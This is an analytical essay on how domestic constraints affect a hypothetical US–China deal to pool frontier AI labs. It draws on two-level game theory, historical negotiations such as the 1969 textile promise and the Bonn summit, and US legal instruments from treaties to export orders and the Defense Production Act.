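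The floor also makes reliability more important. When Beijing had to give up 70, it needed at least a 70% chance of delivery, but now that it must give up 80, it needs at least 80%. If the real chance is 90%, the floor still benefits the United States, because Beijing expects to gain 10 and so signs, and the United States expects to gain 44. If the real chance is 75%, Beijing would have signed without the floor but now refuses. A president who uses opposition at home to extract a larger concession therefore has to give Beijing more confidence that the United States will deliver.

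A negotiator can face some risk of failure and still have a bargaining advantage. In *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, Iida (1993) found that when information about domestic politics is incomplete, ratification may fail, but a constrained negotiator may still expect to do better than an unconstrained one. The expected gain of 44 in the example likewise comes with a risk of failure. But Iida's result is about ratification, and a failed vote normally comes before either side has contributed anything. In the pooling example, Beijing has already spent 70 by the time it finds out whether the labs will cooperate.

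### Voluntary and involuntary defection

Putnam distinguishes two ways of breaking an agreement. A government defects voluntarily when it could keep its promise but breaks it for its own advantage. It defects involuntarily when people at home will not ratify or perform what it promised. A president who accepted China's contribution and then withheld the American models to protect the country's lead would defect voluntarily. If he ordered the transfer and the courts blocked it, or the engineers resigned, he would defect involuntarily.

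Governments usually try to deter cheating by threatening to retaliate. In Fearon's example, two countries leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's. Such threats work on a government that can choose whether to comply, but they would do much less to a president who wanted to deliver and couldn't. Beijing could threaten to withdraw its researchers from the joint lab, but an American founder who never wanted the project might welcome their departure.

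Involuntary defection depends on someone misjudging domestic politics. Putnam points out that negotiators who knew both countries' win-sets exactly would never submit an agreement that was going to fail. Iida likewise concludes from a formal model that incomplete information about domestic actors' preferences is crucial for understanding failed ratifications (*Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, 1996).

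Private labs make this worse because part of their consent comes late. The Senate votes on a treaty once, and Beijing can wait for the result before contributing. Researchers and cloud providers would have to keep cooperating for years, so in Putnam's broad sense they would still be ratifying the deal long after Beijing had made its contribution. The president could ask the labs for their views before signing, but Iida found that polling constituents before a negotiation can lead them to vote strategically, which tightens the constraint. A lab that knew its answer would shape the treaty would have a reason to demand more than it needed to accept the deal.

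The negotiators at the 1978 Bonn summit faced a version of this problem. Germany and Japan irreversibly enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, and the agreement did not protect them if he did nothing. By Putnam's account, the other governments worried a lot about whether Carter could deliver, but little that he would cheat. The Americans had to persuade them that domestic politics severely limited what Carter could promise, and that he could deliver what he did promise. Carter told the press afterwards that the leaders had been careful to promise only what they could deliver.

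A president who offered to pool private labs would have to make both arguments too. Evidence that his power was limited would also weaken his claim that he could deliver a deal. If he told Beijing that founders, investors and engineers would never accept a 55% vote share, Beijing might doubt that they would accept 60%.

#### Why outsiders cannot easily tell the difference

Beijing might not be able to tell voluntary defection from involuntary defection, because in either case the weights don't arrive and the president blames somebody else. Putnam warns that a negotiator may pass off the first as the second. Schelling explains that this is hard to detect because, when a government agrees to recommend an act to its parliament, the other side can see whether the act passes, but the result depends on more than the government's effort. The parties may therefore have to base the bargain on something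 they can observe, even if it isn't quite what they care about. For example, someone who buys votes in a secret election might pay only if the candidate wins.

A pooling treaty written this way would require working copies of the models to be in a named data centre by a certain date, and the president's best efforts would not be enough. Beijing could check compliance, but if the United States failed to comply, Beijing still couldn't tell why.

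When Beijing decides whether to sign, the reason the deal might not be delivered may not matter. A 60% chance of delivery gives it an expected loss of 10 whether the president is unreliable or the labs are. The reason matters more when Beijing tries to improve the odds of delivery. It could threaten a president who might change his mind, but if a lab's owners are the obstacle, offering them better compensation would probably achieve more.

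According to Putnam, doubt about one side's ratification lowers the value of a deal to the other side, which then demands a larger side payment. In the example, Beijing could therefore gain by feigning doubt. It might privately put the chance of delivery at 90% and be willing to sign for an expected gain of 20. If it claims the chance is only 60% and obtains a side payment of 10, its expected gain rises to 30. The president would struggle to prove that Beijing was bluffing, especially if he had spent the previous month describing how difficult the labs were.

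A record of delivering at home would help. Putnam says Robert Strauss's demonstrated ability to deliver was a major strength in the Tokyo Round. But he leaves open how far reputation carries over between a country and its negotiator. No president has delivered a private frontier lab to a foreign government, so Beijing would have no close precedent for judging the promise.

### Cases that blur the distinction

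A single statute can both raise the floor and make delivery uncertain. For example, Congress could allow American labs to join a project only if the United States holds 60% of the votes, and also require a fresh vote before each new model is transferred. The vote-share clause raises the floor, but Beijing can read it and decide whether the deal is still worth making. The transfer clause makes Beijing guess what a future Congress will do. Suppose Beijing values a delivered deal at 100 and the concessions it must make, whether or not the United States delivers, at 70. With a 90% chance of delivery, it expects a gain of 20. If the vote-share clause raises the value of those concessions to 80, the expected gain falls to 10. If the transfer clause also cuts the chance of delivery to 75%, Beijing expects a loss of 5.

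A flat ban on moving weights abroad would be easier to deal with in one respect, because Beijing would know from the start that it wasn't getting the weights. The two sides could then discuss access to models that stayed in the United States. If that access were worth too little to justify China's contribution, the talks would fail, but Beijing would not have contributed 70 to a project that never received the American models.

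The distinction is also hard to apply when a president doesn't want a deal but claims that Congress is stopping him. Before he signs, the claim is a bluff about the least he can accept, and it may win him better terms if Beijing believes it. After he has signed and Beijing has contributed, he can use the same claim to disguise a voluntary defection.

Putnam observes that the chief negotiator has a veto of his own, because a deal that could win ratification will still probably fail if he opposes it. In the case of the Versailles Treaty, Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate favoured ratification with certain reservations, which Britain and France would have accepted. Woodrow Wilson rejected the reservations, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." A foreign government that knew only that the Senate had failed to ratify the treaty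 could easily have overlooked Wilson's part in its defeat.

Beijing might infer something about a president's preferences from whether he chooses to give Congress a veto. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, examines when a negotiator would want to give a domestic agent a veto. If the foreign government is unsure what the negotiator wants, he won't grant a veto when his preferences are too far from the agent's. So a president who volunteers to give Congress a veto may well want much of what Congress wants. Beijing should then be cautious if he claims that he would accept far less but Congress won't let him.

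China could also watch what the president is willing to risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studies costly signals, which are actions that someone who didn't mean to cooperate would be unwilling to take. He finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A president who fought his own party to pass the necessary law before China had contributed anything would be sending such a signal. This would be good evidence that he wanted the deal, but weaker evidence that he could deliver it, since he might win in Congress and still lose the researchers.

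The distinction applies differently if Beijing mainly wants to restrain American labs rather than share their technology. A company's refusal to hand over its weights would not matter to a government that only wanted the company to stop training larger models. Since Washington can forbid firms from acting more reliably than it can make them contribute, Beijing might put the chance that a training ban would hold at 90%. If the other numbers in the example stayed the same, Beijing would expect to gain 20 without any side payment.

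But a government that can restrain its labs with a ban can usually lift the ban, so Beijing would have more reason to worry about voluntary defection. The ban would also have to hold at every leading lab, since one company that broke it could undo much of the benefit, whereas a pool that lacked one lab might still be useful. Forethought's plan relies on both kinds of promise, and a government considering it should assign them different odds of being kept.

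### Whether keeping the labs is leverage in itself

If the labs refuse to join, they remain American, and Beijing still has to compete with them. This helps Washington, but only because the United States has a strong no-agreement outcome, meaning that it would do well without a deal. It would have this advantage even if delivery were certain, so the advantage doesn't show that the United States loses nothing by being unable to deliver.

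Suppose two versions of the United States have equally good labs, but in only one does the government own the labs and have the power to transfer them. Both countries keep the labs if talks fail, so both can credibly threaten to walk away. Only the one that owns its labs can also make an offer that Beijing fully trusts. Being unable to deliver a deal therefore makes a government's offer worth less without strengthening its threat to walk away.

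The same result holds with the earlier numbers. Suppose delivery is certain, so the parties have 60 to divide, but the United States now values no deal at 20. An even split of the gains over no deal gives it 40 rather than 30, and the extra 10 comes entirely from its better alternative.

American strength could also make an unreliable promise acceptable. Suppose Beijing expects to lose the race and values having no deal at −20. If the United States fails to deliver, Beijing is back in the race and has lost its contribution of 70. Delivery is now worth 120 more to Beijing than non-delivery, so it will risk the 70 if the chance of delivery is at least 70/120, or about 58%. At a 60% chance, Beijing would sign without a side payment, whereas it refused to when having no deal was worth 0.

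Unreliability reduces what Washington can bargain for, even if Beijing accepts a 60% chance that Washington will deliver. At 60%, Beijing is only 2 points better off than with no deal, while at 90% it would be 38 points better off. Washington could have bargained for part of that difference if its promise had been more reliable.

The two sources of power could also change independently. If Chinese labs caught up, the United States would have a weaker alternative to a deal, but its government would still not own the American labs. A strong alternative can also make agreement less likely. Putnam expects self-sufficient countries to drive harder bargains but make fewer agreements, because more of their people are content without one. Washington might therefore have the most leverage over a joint project when Americans see the least need for it.

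Being unable to deliver does protect a country, but only when another country is trying to coerce it. Schelling notes that the secret ballot hinders a voter who wants to sell his vote, because he can't prove how he voted. The same secrecy protects a voter who fears coercion. If Beijing threatened to cut off a vital import unless it received American models, a president who plainly couldn't supply them might be safer. In a pooling deal, however, he would be like the voter who wants to sell, because he would be offering the labs in exchange for something from China.

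## What past negotiations show

In November 1969 Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, promised President Nixon that private Japanese companies would export less, without having asked the companies. He took almost two years to deliver. This is probably the closest case in the literature on two-level games to a president making promises about what private AI labs will do. In most of the other cases, the obstacle at home was a legislature or another part of the government.

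### The textile promise of 1969

Richard Nixon wanted Japan to sell fewer synthetic textiles in the United States. American textile companies had given generously to his 1968 campaign, according to the historian Michael Schaller in *The Nixon 'Shocks' and U.S.-Japan Strategic Relations*. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, wanted the United States to return Okinawa, which it controlled and where it kept nuclear weapons. He had told parliament that he would seek the island's return without them.

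Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, linked the two questions through a private channel with Kei Wakaizumi, an academic close to Sato. On September 30, 1969, Kissinger gave Wakaizumi the American minimum conditions for nuclear use of Okinawa in an emergency and for textiles.

*Briefing Paper Prepared for President Nixon*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, sets out the terms. Limits would cover all textiles made of wool, man-made fibres or blends of the two. Imports could not exceed their level in a 12-month period ending no later than June 30, 1969, plus an allowance for growth in the American market. The limits would last at least five years, and the two governments would settle their part by the end of 1969. In the paper's words, Sato "holds himself personally responsible" for getting the agreement through talks in Geneva.

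Much of this was for show. Neither government would publicly link textiles with Okinawa, and the Japanese asked the Americans to take a tougher position in Geneva than the one the two sides had already agreed on. The document gives no reason for the request, but presumably it would let Japan's negotiators appear to have talked the Americans down.

Sato accepted the American formula without consulting the manufacturers or the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), although he needed both to carry it out. According to Schaller, Sato feared being accused of selling out the textile industry to recover Okinawa, so he kept the bargain secret from the people it would hurt. Two days before Sato reached Washington, Wakaizumi made what Kissinger called a "frantic phone call" to say that the prime minister could not announce the textile terms there.

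Accounts differ on what Sato then told Nixon in private. One member of Kissinger's staff remembered something vague like "I will do my best to solve the problem". Kissinger insisted that Sato had taken full responsibility and vowed to keep his word. The two leaders shook hands on it, and Nixon announced that Okinawa would return to Japan by 1972. In December Sato's party and its allies won 303 of the 486 seats in the lower house.

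By March 1970 Sato had missed the deadline in the textile talks, and he told a senior diplomat in Washington to find "a way of sneaking off behind the scenes" through a secret meeting with Kissinger, according to The Japan Times' *Sato eyed secret talks to resolve U.S. textiles row* (2011). When Sato visited Nixon again in October, Nixon told him that they had settled the question a year earlier and that only implementation remained. Sato apologised and promised to act immediately, but months later he had still achieved nothing.

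Secrecy explains much of this. Recovering Okinawa was very popular in Japan, and officials who knew that textiles were part of the deal might have given way. But they didn't know about the bargain, so they saw only an American demand that would hurt a Japanese industry. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on Japan describes this weakness of secret linkage. Kissinger complained of having to sell bureaucrats policies that "must seem pretty ridiculous to them", because the policies made sense only as part of agreements they knew nothing about.

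#### How Washington got its agreement

In March 1971 the Japanese textile industry bypassed both governments by announcing a voluntary three-year limit on exports, which it had worked out with Wilbur Mills, a powerful Democratic congressman. American textile spokesmen ridiculed the limit as too lax. Nixon rejected it within days and said Japan must negotiate with his government or face quotas set by law. The threat was weaker than it sounded because, according to Schaller, Mills had told a White House aide that the private deal would spare Nixon and himself from supporting a quota bill they both secretly opposed.

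Pressing Sato harder was also risky. In December 1970 Secretary of State Rogers had warned Nixon that the dispute might leave Sato too weak to choose his own successor (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*). A government that punishes a foreign leader for failing to deliver may end up dealing with a successor who is less willing to try.

Nixon pressed Japan anyway. In July 1971 he announced that he would visit China, and Japan's government learned of it minutes before he spoke. The British journalist Henry Brandon, quoted in a paper at the National Security Archive, wrote that Nixon deliberately snubbed Sato by giving him no warning, because he was angry about the broken textile promise. In August Nixon put a 10% surcharge on imports and declared a national emergency. The declaration mattered because the Trading with the Enemy Act gave the president power over international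 trade in a national emergency, so he could impose quotas without waiting for Congress, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the dispute, which draws on the main study of it, *The Textile Wrangle* (Destler, Fukui and Sato, 1979).

On September 10 Nixon told Japan's foreign minister that it had become almost impossible to restrain the forces building up in the United States, and that he could wait until October 15 at the latest. When the minister asked what would happen then, Nixon replied that he could not say, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1971). He privately told his advisers that using the Act "would be very bad", but that they had to maintain the threat. Japan's new trade minister, Kakuei Tanaka, and the American negotiator, David Kennedy, signed an agreement in Tokyo by the deadline.

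#### What kind of failure it was

Sato's promise is only a loose example of involuntary defection, though Putnam cites it as one. Sato chose not to find out whether the firms would cooperate, and Schaller suspects that he hoped to reopen the terms later. His government managed to deliver in 1971, so the obstacle could be overcome.

In 1969 the Japanese firms could refuse an agreement and go on exporting. By October 1971 refusal seemed likely to bring American quotas, which would probably have been worse for them than limits negotiated by their own minister. A foreign government's threat can therefore work on the people blocking a deal, as well as on the leader who signed it, if that government has some way to hurt them. Washington could hurt the Japanese firms because it controlled the market in which they wanted to sell. Beijing has no similar hold over the leading American labs, which do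 little business in China, so the pressure on them would have to come from the president.

In the Okinawa bargain, Sato kept the promises he could carry out himself, but the one that needed private firms to cut sales went unfulfilled for almost two years. He made both kinds of promise in the same weeks, through some of the same people. The ones he kept were about military bases. He gave the agreed speech about using the Okinawa bases to defend South Korea and Taiwan. According to Wakaizumi, he also signed a secret agreement that let the Americans bring nuclear weapons back in an emergency. This is a single case, and signing a paper about a hypothetical emergency is easier than cutting sales, but the contrast supports the idea that a leader's promise is weaker when he doesn't control what he is promising.

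Sato also asked less of firms than a pooling deal would require. He wanted them to sell a little less of a product they would keep making, whereas a president would be asking labs to hand over their most valuable asset.

The American side also had minimum terms it had to secure. A week before the signing, Kennedy told Nixon that six points were still open. He thought four could be resolved, but the Americans couldn't give way on the other two "and keep our textile people with us". Nixon had used the same domestic pressure as an argument with Japan's foreign minister. Japan signed, but it was also facing an import surcharge and the threat of quotas, so nobody can say how much the domestic constraint helped the Americans.

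The United States still held Okinawa in October 1971, although Nixon thought his mistake had been to give it up first. "All we got was a promise," he told his advisers. "Never again." Senator Strom Thurmond had demanded textile concessions in return for the island in June 1971, but Nixon kept the two questions separate. His staff had concluded in 1969 that the United States might lose its bases on Okinawa if it refused to return the island. The ability to withhold something protects a government only if it can accept the consequences of withholding it.

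### When the Senate or Congress is the obstacle

The Panama Canal negotiations involved a much clearer constraint. The secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators, two-thirds of the chamber, would have to accept the treaty. Jimmy Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously endanger ratification. The warning was honest, as the Senate approved the two canal treaties in 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one more than needed.

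Putnam cites Carter's warning to Panama as an example of American negotiators exploiting a constraint at home. We know from it that they used the tactic, but not what they gained. Measuring the gain would require knowing what Panama would have accepted if a simple majority had been enough for ratification. Putnam also reports that public controversy seems to have reduced both sides' room to negotiate, so the attention that made Carter's warning believable may also have made agreement harder.

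During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to pass the change. Under this customs rule, which applied mainly to certain chemicals, the United States charged duty on the price of the competing American product instead of the price of the import. If a foreign chemical cost $100 and its American rival cost $150, a 20% duty came to $30 rather than $20.

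European governments had partly protected themselves by making some of their own tariff cuts on chemicals conditional on abolition. They therefore lost less than Beijing does in the earlier example, where it contributes 70 before learning whether the labs will cooperate. Congress later guaranteed trade agreements a yes-or-no vote, because America's partners had become wary of a legislature that could reject parts of a deal.

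The Kyoto Protocol on climate change is harder to classify. The US Senate made the domestic constraint on American negotiators clear in July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto, when it voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would require new emissions limits from rich countries without commitments from developing countries in the same period.

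The Americans won several concessions at Kyoto. Countries could trade emissions allowances and earn credit for projects in developing countries, and the targets covered six greenhouse gases and took some account of forests. All of this made the treaty cheaper for the United States. But Washington had been asking for emissions trading before the Senate voted, so the resolution may have had little to do with winning it. The Americans also accepted a cut of 7% below 1990 levels, though they had arrived proposing only to return to those levels. They did not get the Senate's main demand, which was emissions limits for developing countries.

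Governments had agreed in 1995 that this round of talks would not impose new commitments on developing countries. On the issue the Senate cared about most, the least it would accept was therefore more than the other side would give. The Clinton administration still signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998. It said it would not send the treaty to the Senate until key developing countries agreed to participate meaningfully, and it never did send it. George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. The Senate's position had not stopped the administration from signing, so the signature gave other governments little assurance that the United States would join.

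### How division at home helped at Bonn

The 1978 Bonn summit is the hopeful case in this literature because the governments struck a broad bargain and carried out almost all of it. Alongside Carter's promise on oil prices, West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to extra stimulus worth 1% of national output, and Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised new efforts to reach 7% growth.

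Putnam's explanation is that each government contained a minority that already wanted what foreign governments were demanding. In Bonn, officials in the chancellor's office and the economics ministry favoured more stimulus, but the finance ministry and the central bank opposed it. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. In Tokyo, MITI and its allies used American pressure against the finance ministry. One finance official attributed the result 70% to foreign pressure and 30% to internal politics, while someone at MITI guessed it was half and half.

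American negotiators invited other governments to press the United States harder on oil imports. Carter's economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy, but his political aides opposed it. After months of argument inside the administration, he decided in April 1979 to lift oil price controls gradually. His domestic advisers got the final step delayed until after the 1980 election.

The foreign promises mattered because they changed what people at home could get. Suppose a legislator opposes higher oil prices but would accept them in return for more export jobs. Congress can't create those jobs by making Germany's economy grow faster, but an international deal might. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. Sato had a similar trade available, between Okinawa and textiles, but he kept half of it secret.

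A pooling deal that followed the Bonn pattern would need people inside the American system who already wanted part of what Beijing was asking for. They might include researchers who wanted a slower race and firms that expected to lose it. That is speculation, and Putnam admits it is hard to establish what the Bonn governments would have done without a deal.

### What comparative studies have found

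Hand-picked cases can illustrate the Schelling conjecture but cannot show how often it holds. In *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000) tried to narrow the question by comparing partners of similar economic weight. If neither side is much stronger, market size cannot easily explain who wins, and domestic institutions become a more likely explanation.

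Clark and colleagues note that the Kennedy Round clearly favoured the new six-member Common Market over a dominant United States. The Uruguay Round, which ended in 1993, had a more even outcome, although Europe had grown much larger by then. If bargaining strength depended on size, Europe should have done better in the later round. The United States also seems to have done worse against the Europeans than against most of its other trade partners. They attribute this pattern to the need for European governments to agree among themselves before their negotiator can change position.

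Their detailed evidence comes from one negotiation, the Uruguay Round talks on agriculture between 1986 and 1993. A single negotiation can show the mechanism operating but is weak evidence of its average effect. Some of the broader evidence they cite also fits their argument awkwardly. Bayard and Elliott studied 91 cases from 1974 to 1994 in which the United States used a law that allows trade retaliation. American success rates rose over time, especially against Europe. That counts against explanations based on market size, but it doesn't obviously support an explanation based on Europe's constraints, unless those constraints were weakening.

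Research on bargaining within the EU offers somewhat firmer support. Hug and König (2002) found that governments negotiating the 1997 Amsterdam Treaty, which amended the EU's founding rules, dropped about half of the draft proposals to make ratification possible. They also found that governments facing harder ratification at home did better at removing proposals they disliked. The power to keep an item out of a treaty is different, though, from the power to win a larger share of something both sides want.

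Elections provide another test, because their dates are often fixed before the talks begin. Rickard and Caraway (2014) found that International Monetary Fund loans negotiated within six months before a democratic election carried milder conditions on labour-market reform. This is close to what the conjecture predicts, since a government facing voters can plausibly say that harsh terms would make it lose. But a government that could not get mild terms might have waited until after the vote, and its loan would then count as one negotiated outside the pre-election period.

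*International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) suggests that the effect of elections depends on how people vote. In a numerical example from its model, a foreign power can demand concessions of one third or two thirds. With no election ahead, a dovish leader would accept two thirds and a hawkish one only one third, so the hawk gets the better deal. The ranking can change if voters look ahead. They know that a hawk can renegotiate a bad agreement by threatening to leave it. A hawk in office may then reject a reasonable deal before the election, because settling the matter would remove a reason to re-elect her. In extreme cases she may sign a worse deal than the dove would.

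#### The deals that never happened

All of these studies have a selection problem. Talks that fail early produce no terms to compare, so a study of signed agreements leaves out the cases in which a constraint did the most damage.

The 100-point example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the United States enters ten such negotiations. The other side will concede at most 70 points in five of them and at most 58 in the other five. Without a floor, the United States gets 55 in the first group and 49 in the second, as before, for an average of 52. With a floor of 60, it gets 60 in the first group and no deal, worth 40, in the second, for an average of 50.

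A researcher who looked only at signed agreements would see an average of 60 with the floor and 52 without it, and would conclude that the floor was worth eight points. But counting the five failures at 40 each lowers the average with the floor to 50, so the floor made the country slightly worse off.

Clark and colleagues argue that a domestic veto improves the terms of an agreement, but they acknowledge assuming that the chance of reaching one is the same with or without the veto. In Putnam's theory, that chance falls as the veto player becomes harder to satisfy.

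Doubts about whether a government can keep its promise can also stop a deal before it is signed. Putnam reports that such doubts were a key obstacle to Western economic cooperation between 1985 and 1987. The Germans doubted that Ronald Reagan could get a budget cut through American politics, however sincerely he promised one. Deals lost this way leave no broken agreement, so the famous failures, such as Sato's, come from the smaller group of cases in which somebody trusted a promise enough to act on it.

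### From textiles to frontier AI

The cases differ most usefully in who could block the deal and in what the negotiators knew when they made it.

| Case | Who could block it | What negotiators knew when they agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles, 1969 | Japanese firms and MITI | Sato had not consulted them | Broken promise, then a deal under threat in 1971 |
| Panama Canal | 34 senators | The exact number of votes required | Treaties passed with one vote to spare |
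| American Selling Price | Congress | That Congress still had to act | Congress refused |
| Bonn, 1978 | Congress and factions in each government | That Carter's powers were limited | Almost all of it carried out |
| Kyoto | The Senate | The Senate's conditions, in writing | Signed but never submitted |

Panama is the best example of a floor, though the floor's effect on the terms is unproven. In the textile and American Selling Price cases, governments did not deliver what they had promised. Kyoto is an example of both, because the Senate had announced a floor and the president signed an agreement that fell below it. At Bonn, the governments openly discussed their problem with delivery and then overcame it.

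Trade cases probably understate the harm a failed pooling deal would do. Customs officers can count imported cloth, and a government that thinks its partner is cheating can impose quotas the following year, but there is no reliable way to take back a copy of a model's weights. Delay would also do more harm. The cloth was still worth limiting when the deal was signed in Tokyo, twenty-three months after Sato's handshake, whereas a frontier model would be several generations out of date after the same delay.

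In other respects, a security deal might be easier to carry out. Presidents usually have more freedom in security policy than in trade, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the return of Okinawa to Japan once Nixon had secured the bases they cared about. But generals work for the president, and the bases belonged to the two governments. Although frontier AI would come up in security talks, much of what a president had to deliver would belong to companies, as the textiles did in the negotiations with Japan.

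## What Congress and the courts allow a president to promise

The promise to abolish the American Selling Price required one act of Congress, which Congress did not pass. A promise to pool private AI labs could require a treaty, a new law and a very large appropriation, and might then be challenged in several lawsuits. How many of these obstacles a president faces depends on what he offers. He can open talks on his own authority, and he can cut foreigners off from an American model within a day. Making an unwilling lab work on a joint project is much harder. Taking over the lab would almost certainly require new legislation, and probably more than a trillion dollars.

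### Treaties, laws and executive agreements

An American president can make a binding international agreement in three ways. A treaty, the only one the Constitution describes, needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. A congressional-executive agreement needs a simple majority in each house, although a Senate minority can usually hold up a bill until 60 senators vote to end debate. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers and needs no vote.

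Arms control is probably the nearest parallel to a deal on frontier AI, and presidents have submitted arms agreements either to the Senate as treaties or to both houses of Congress. The Senate approved the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in under six months, but took more than eight months to approve the New START treaty of 2010. In 1999 it rejected a nuclear test ban that Bill Clinton had signed three years earlier. Richard Nixon took his 1972 interim agreement on missile numbers to both houses, which approved it about four months after he signed it. Congress added a request that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Two years later, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. The request seems to have set a minimum for what Ford could accept, though he may have wanted equality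 anyway.

A president might want to avoid Congress, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Act requires either a treaty or Congress's approval for a deal that limits American armaments in a militarily significant manner. No court has decided whether a frontier model is an armament, but senators who disliked the deal would surely argue that it is. A successor could also cancel a sole executive agreement, which is made without Congress, as easily as the president had made it. Treaties are only somewhat safer. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after giving six months' notice, without asking the Senate.

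Executive agreements can affect private property rights. In January 1981 Jimmy Carter secured the release of the American hostages in Tehran partly by agreeing to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and move the claims to a new tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company with a claim of more than $3 million, objected that he had bargained away its property. The Supreme Court upheld the agreement within six months. But the justices relied on an emergency statute and on a long history of Congress accepting such settlements, and the company could still pursue its claim before the tribunal. Presidents have no comparable history of giving a company's technology to a rival power.

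A ratified treaty may also be unenforceable in domestic courts. In 2004 the International Court of Justice told the United States to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans on death row, because the authorities had not told them they could contact their consulate. President Bush ordered state courts to comply. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It held that the treaties behind the judgment were not self-executing, meaning that American courts could not enforce them until Congress passed a law. It also held that the president could not order the states to comply on his own authority. Congress passed no such law, and Texas executed José Medellín that August.

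This is a much purer case of involuntary defection than Sato's textile promise, because Bush wanted to comply and had the support of ratified treaties, but the people who had to act did not answer to him. A treaty promising Beijing working copies of a lab's models could fail in the same way. Negotiators can try to write a treaty so that courts will apply it directly, but they cannot use it to fund the project, because the Constitution requires Congress to appropriate money by law. If the project has to pay for chips, staff or a company, the House of Representatives must also approve the money, even after 67 senators have consented to the treaty.

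A vote that comes before Beijing contributes anything raises the American floor, while a later vote on money or legislation lowers deliverability. Several later steps together can lower it a lot. In the earlier invented example, Beijing would sign only if the chance of delivery was at least 70%. Suppose the deal still has to survive an appropriation, a lawsuit and a possible staff walkout, each with an independent 90% chance of going well. The chance of delivery is then about 73%. A fourth step with the same odds reduces it to 66%, which is too low for Beijing to sign.

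| What the president promises | Legal instrument | Who can block it | How long it takes | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To talk, or share the government's own information | Non-binding statement or sole executive agreement | Congress, by withholding money | Days to months | Little |
| To keep a model from foreigners | Export-control order | Courts, on narrow grounds | Hours or days | Little at first, but a president can lift the order |
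| To stop a lab training new models | New statute, perhaps with a treaty | Either house, then the courts | Months to years | Raises the floor, and lowers deliverability if the law comes after signing |
| To make a lab work on the project | Defense Production Act | Courts, Congress by letting the Act lapse, staff by resigning | Days to order, months or years to enforce | Lowers deliverability |
| To transfer a lab's assets or control | Statute, appropriation and compensation | Either house, then the courts | Probably a year or more | Does both |

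### Promises to talk and to share information

Congress can complicate even talks with a foreign government. Since 2011 its spending laws have carried the Wolf Amendment, which restricts bilateral work with China by NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. When that office's director joined talks with Chinese officials in 2011 anyway, the Justice Department defended him, arguing that Congress may not dictate who conducts diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that he had broken the law. The talks had already taken place by then, so the restriction did little to stop a president who wanted them.

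Information that labs give the government is harder to share. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's secrets unless a law authorises it. A president could give Beijing his own government's assessment of a dangerous capability, but he would need the lab's permission or a statute to hand over its training methods or the detailed results of tests on its models. If he promises information without checking whose it is, he is less likely to be able to keep the promise.

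### Promises to restrain a lab

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It required the company to suspend access for any foreign national "whether inside or outside ...", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

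Anthropic suspended access the same day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That evening, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and worked to have it lifted, which took until late June.

An order like this works so fast partly because the company has few ways to fight it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual court review of federal agency actions, so a lab would mostly have to argue that the order was unconstitutional. Congress did not have to vote either, since it had delegated the power years before.

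The suspension is good evidence that a president can keep a finished model away from foreigners, but weaker evidence that he can stop a lab from building the next one. Export controls cover the transfer of technology to foreigners, including foreign researchers at an American lab, so an order could disrupt training at a lab that employs many of them. But no federal statute plainly allows a president to forbid an American company with American staff from training a model in the United States. Forethought's plan would therefore need a new US law. In the earlier example, the 90% chance that a training ban would hold is based on the assumption that Congress has already passed such a law.

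The labs would probably challenge a statutory ban in court. A ban would leave a company owning its chips and models, so it wouldn't be an outright seizure. Courts would decide whether the government owed compensation by weighing the owner's loss, the expectations behind the investment and the character of the rule. Governments usually win such cases, but a company that had lost its main line of work would have a serious claim. It might also argue that a ban on writing and training software restricts speech. For Beijing, a statute would still be more durable than an export order, because a president can lift an order as quickly as he issued it, while repealing a statute takes another vote in both houses.

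### Promises that a lab will work on the project

The main law for compelling companies to act is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains the 1950 act's three surviving parts. Title I lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts for materials and services and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII includes a power to make voluntary agreements with industry.

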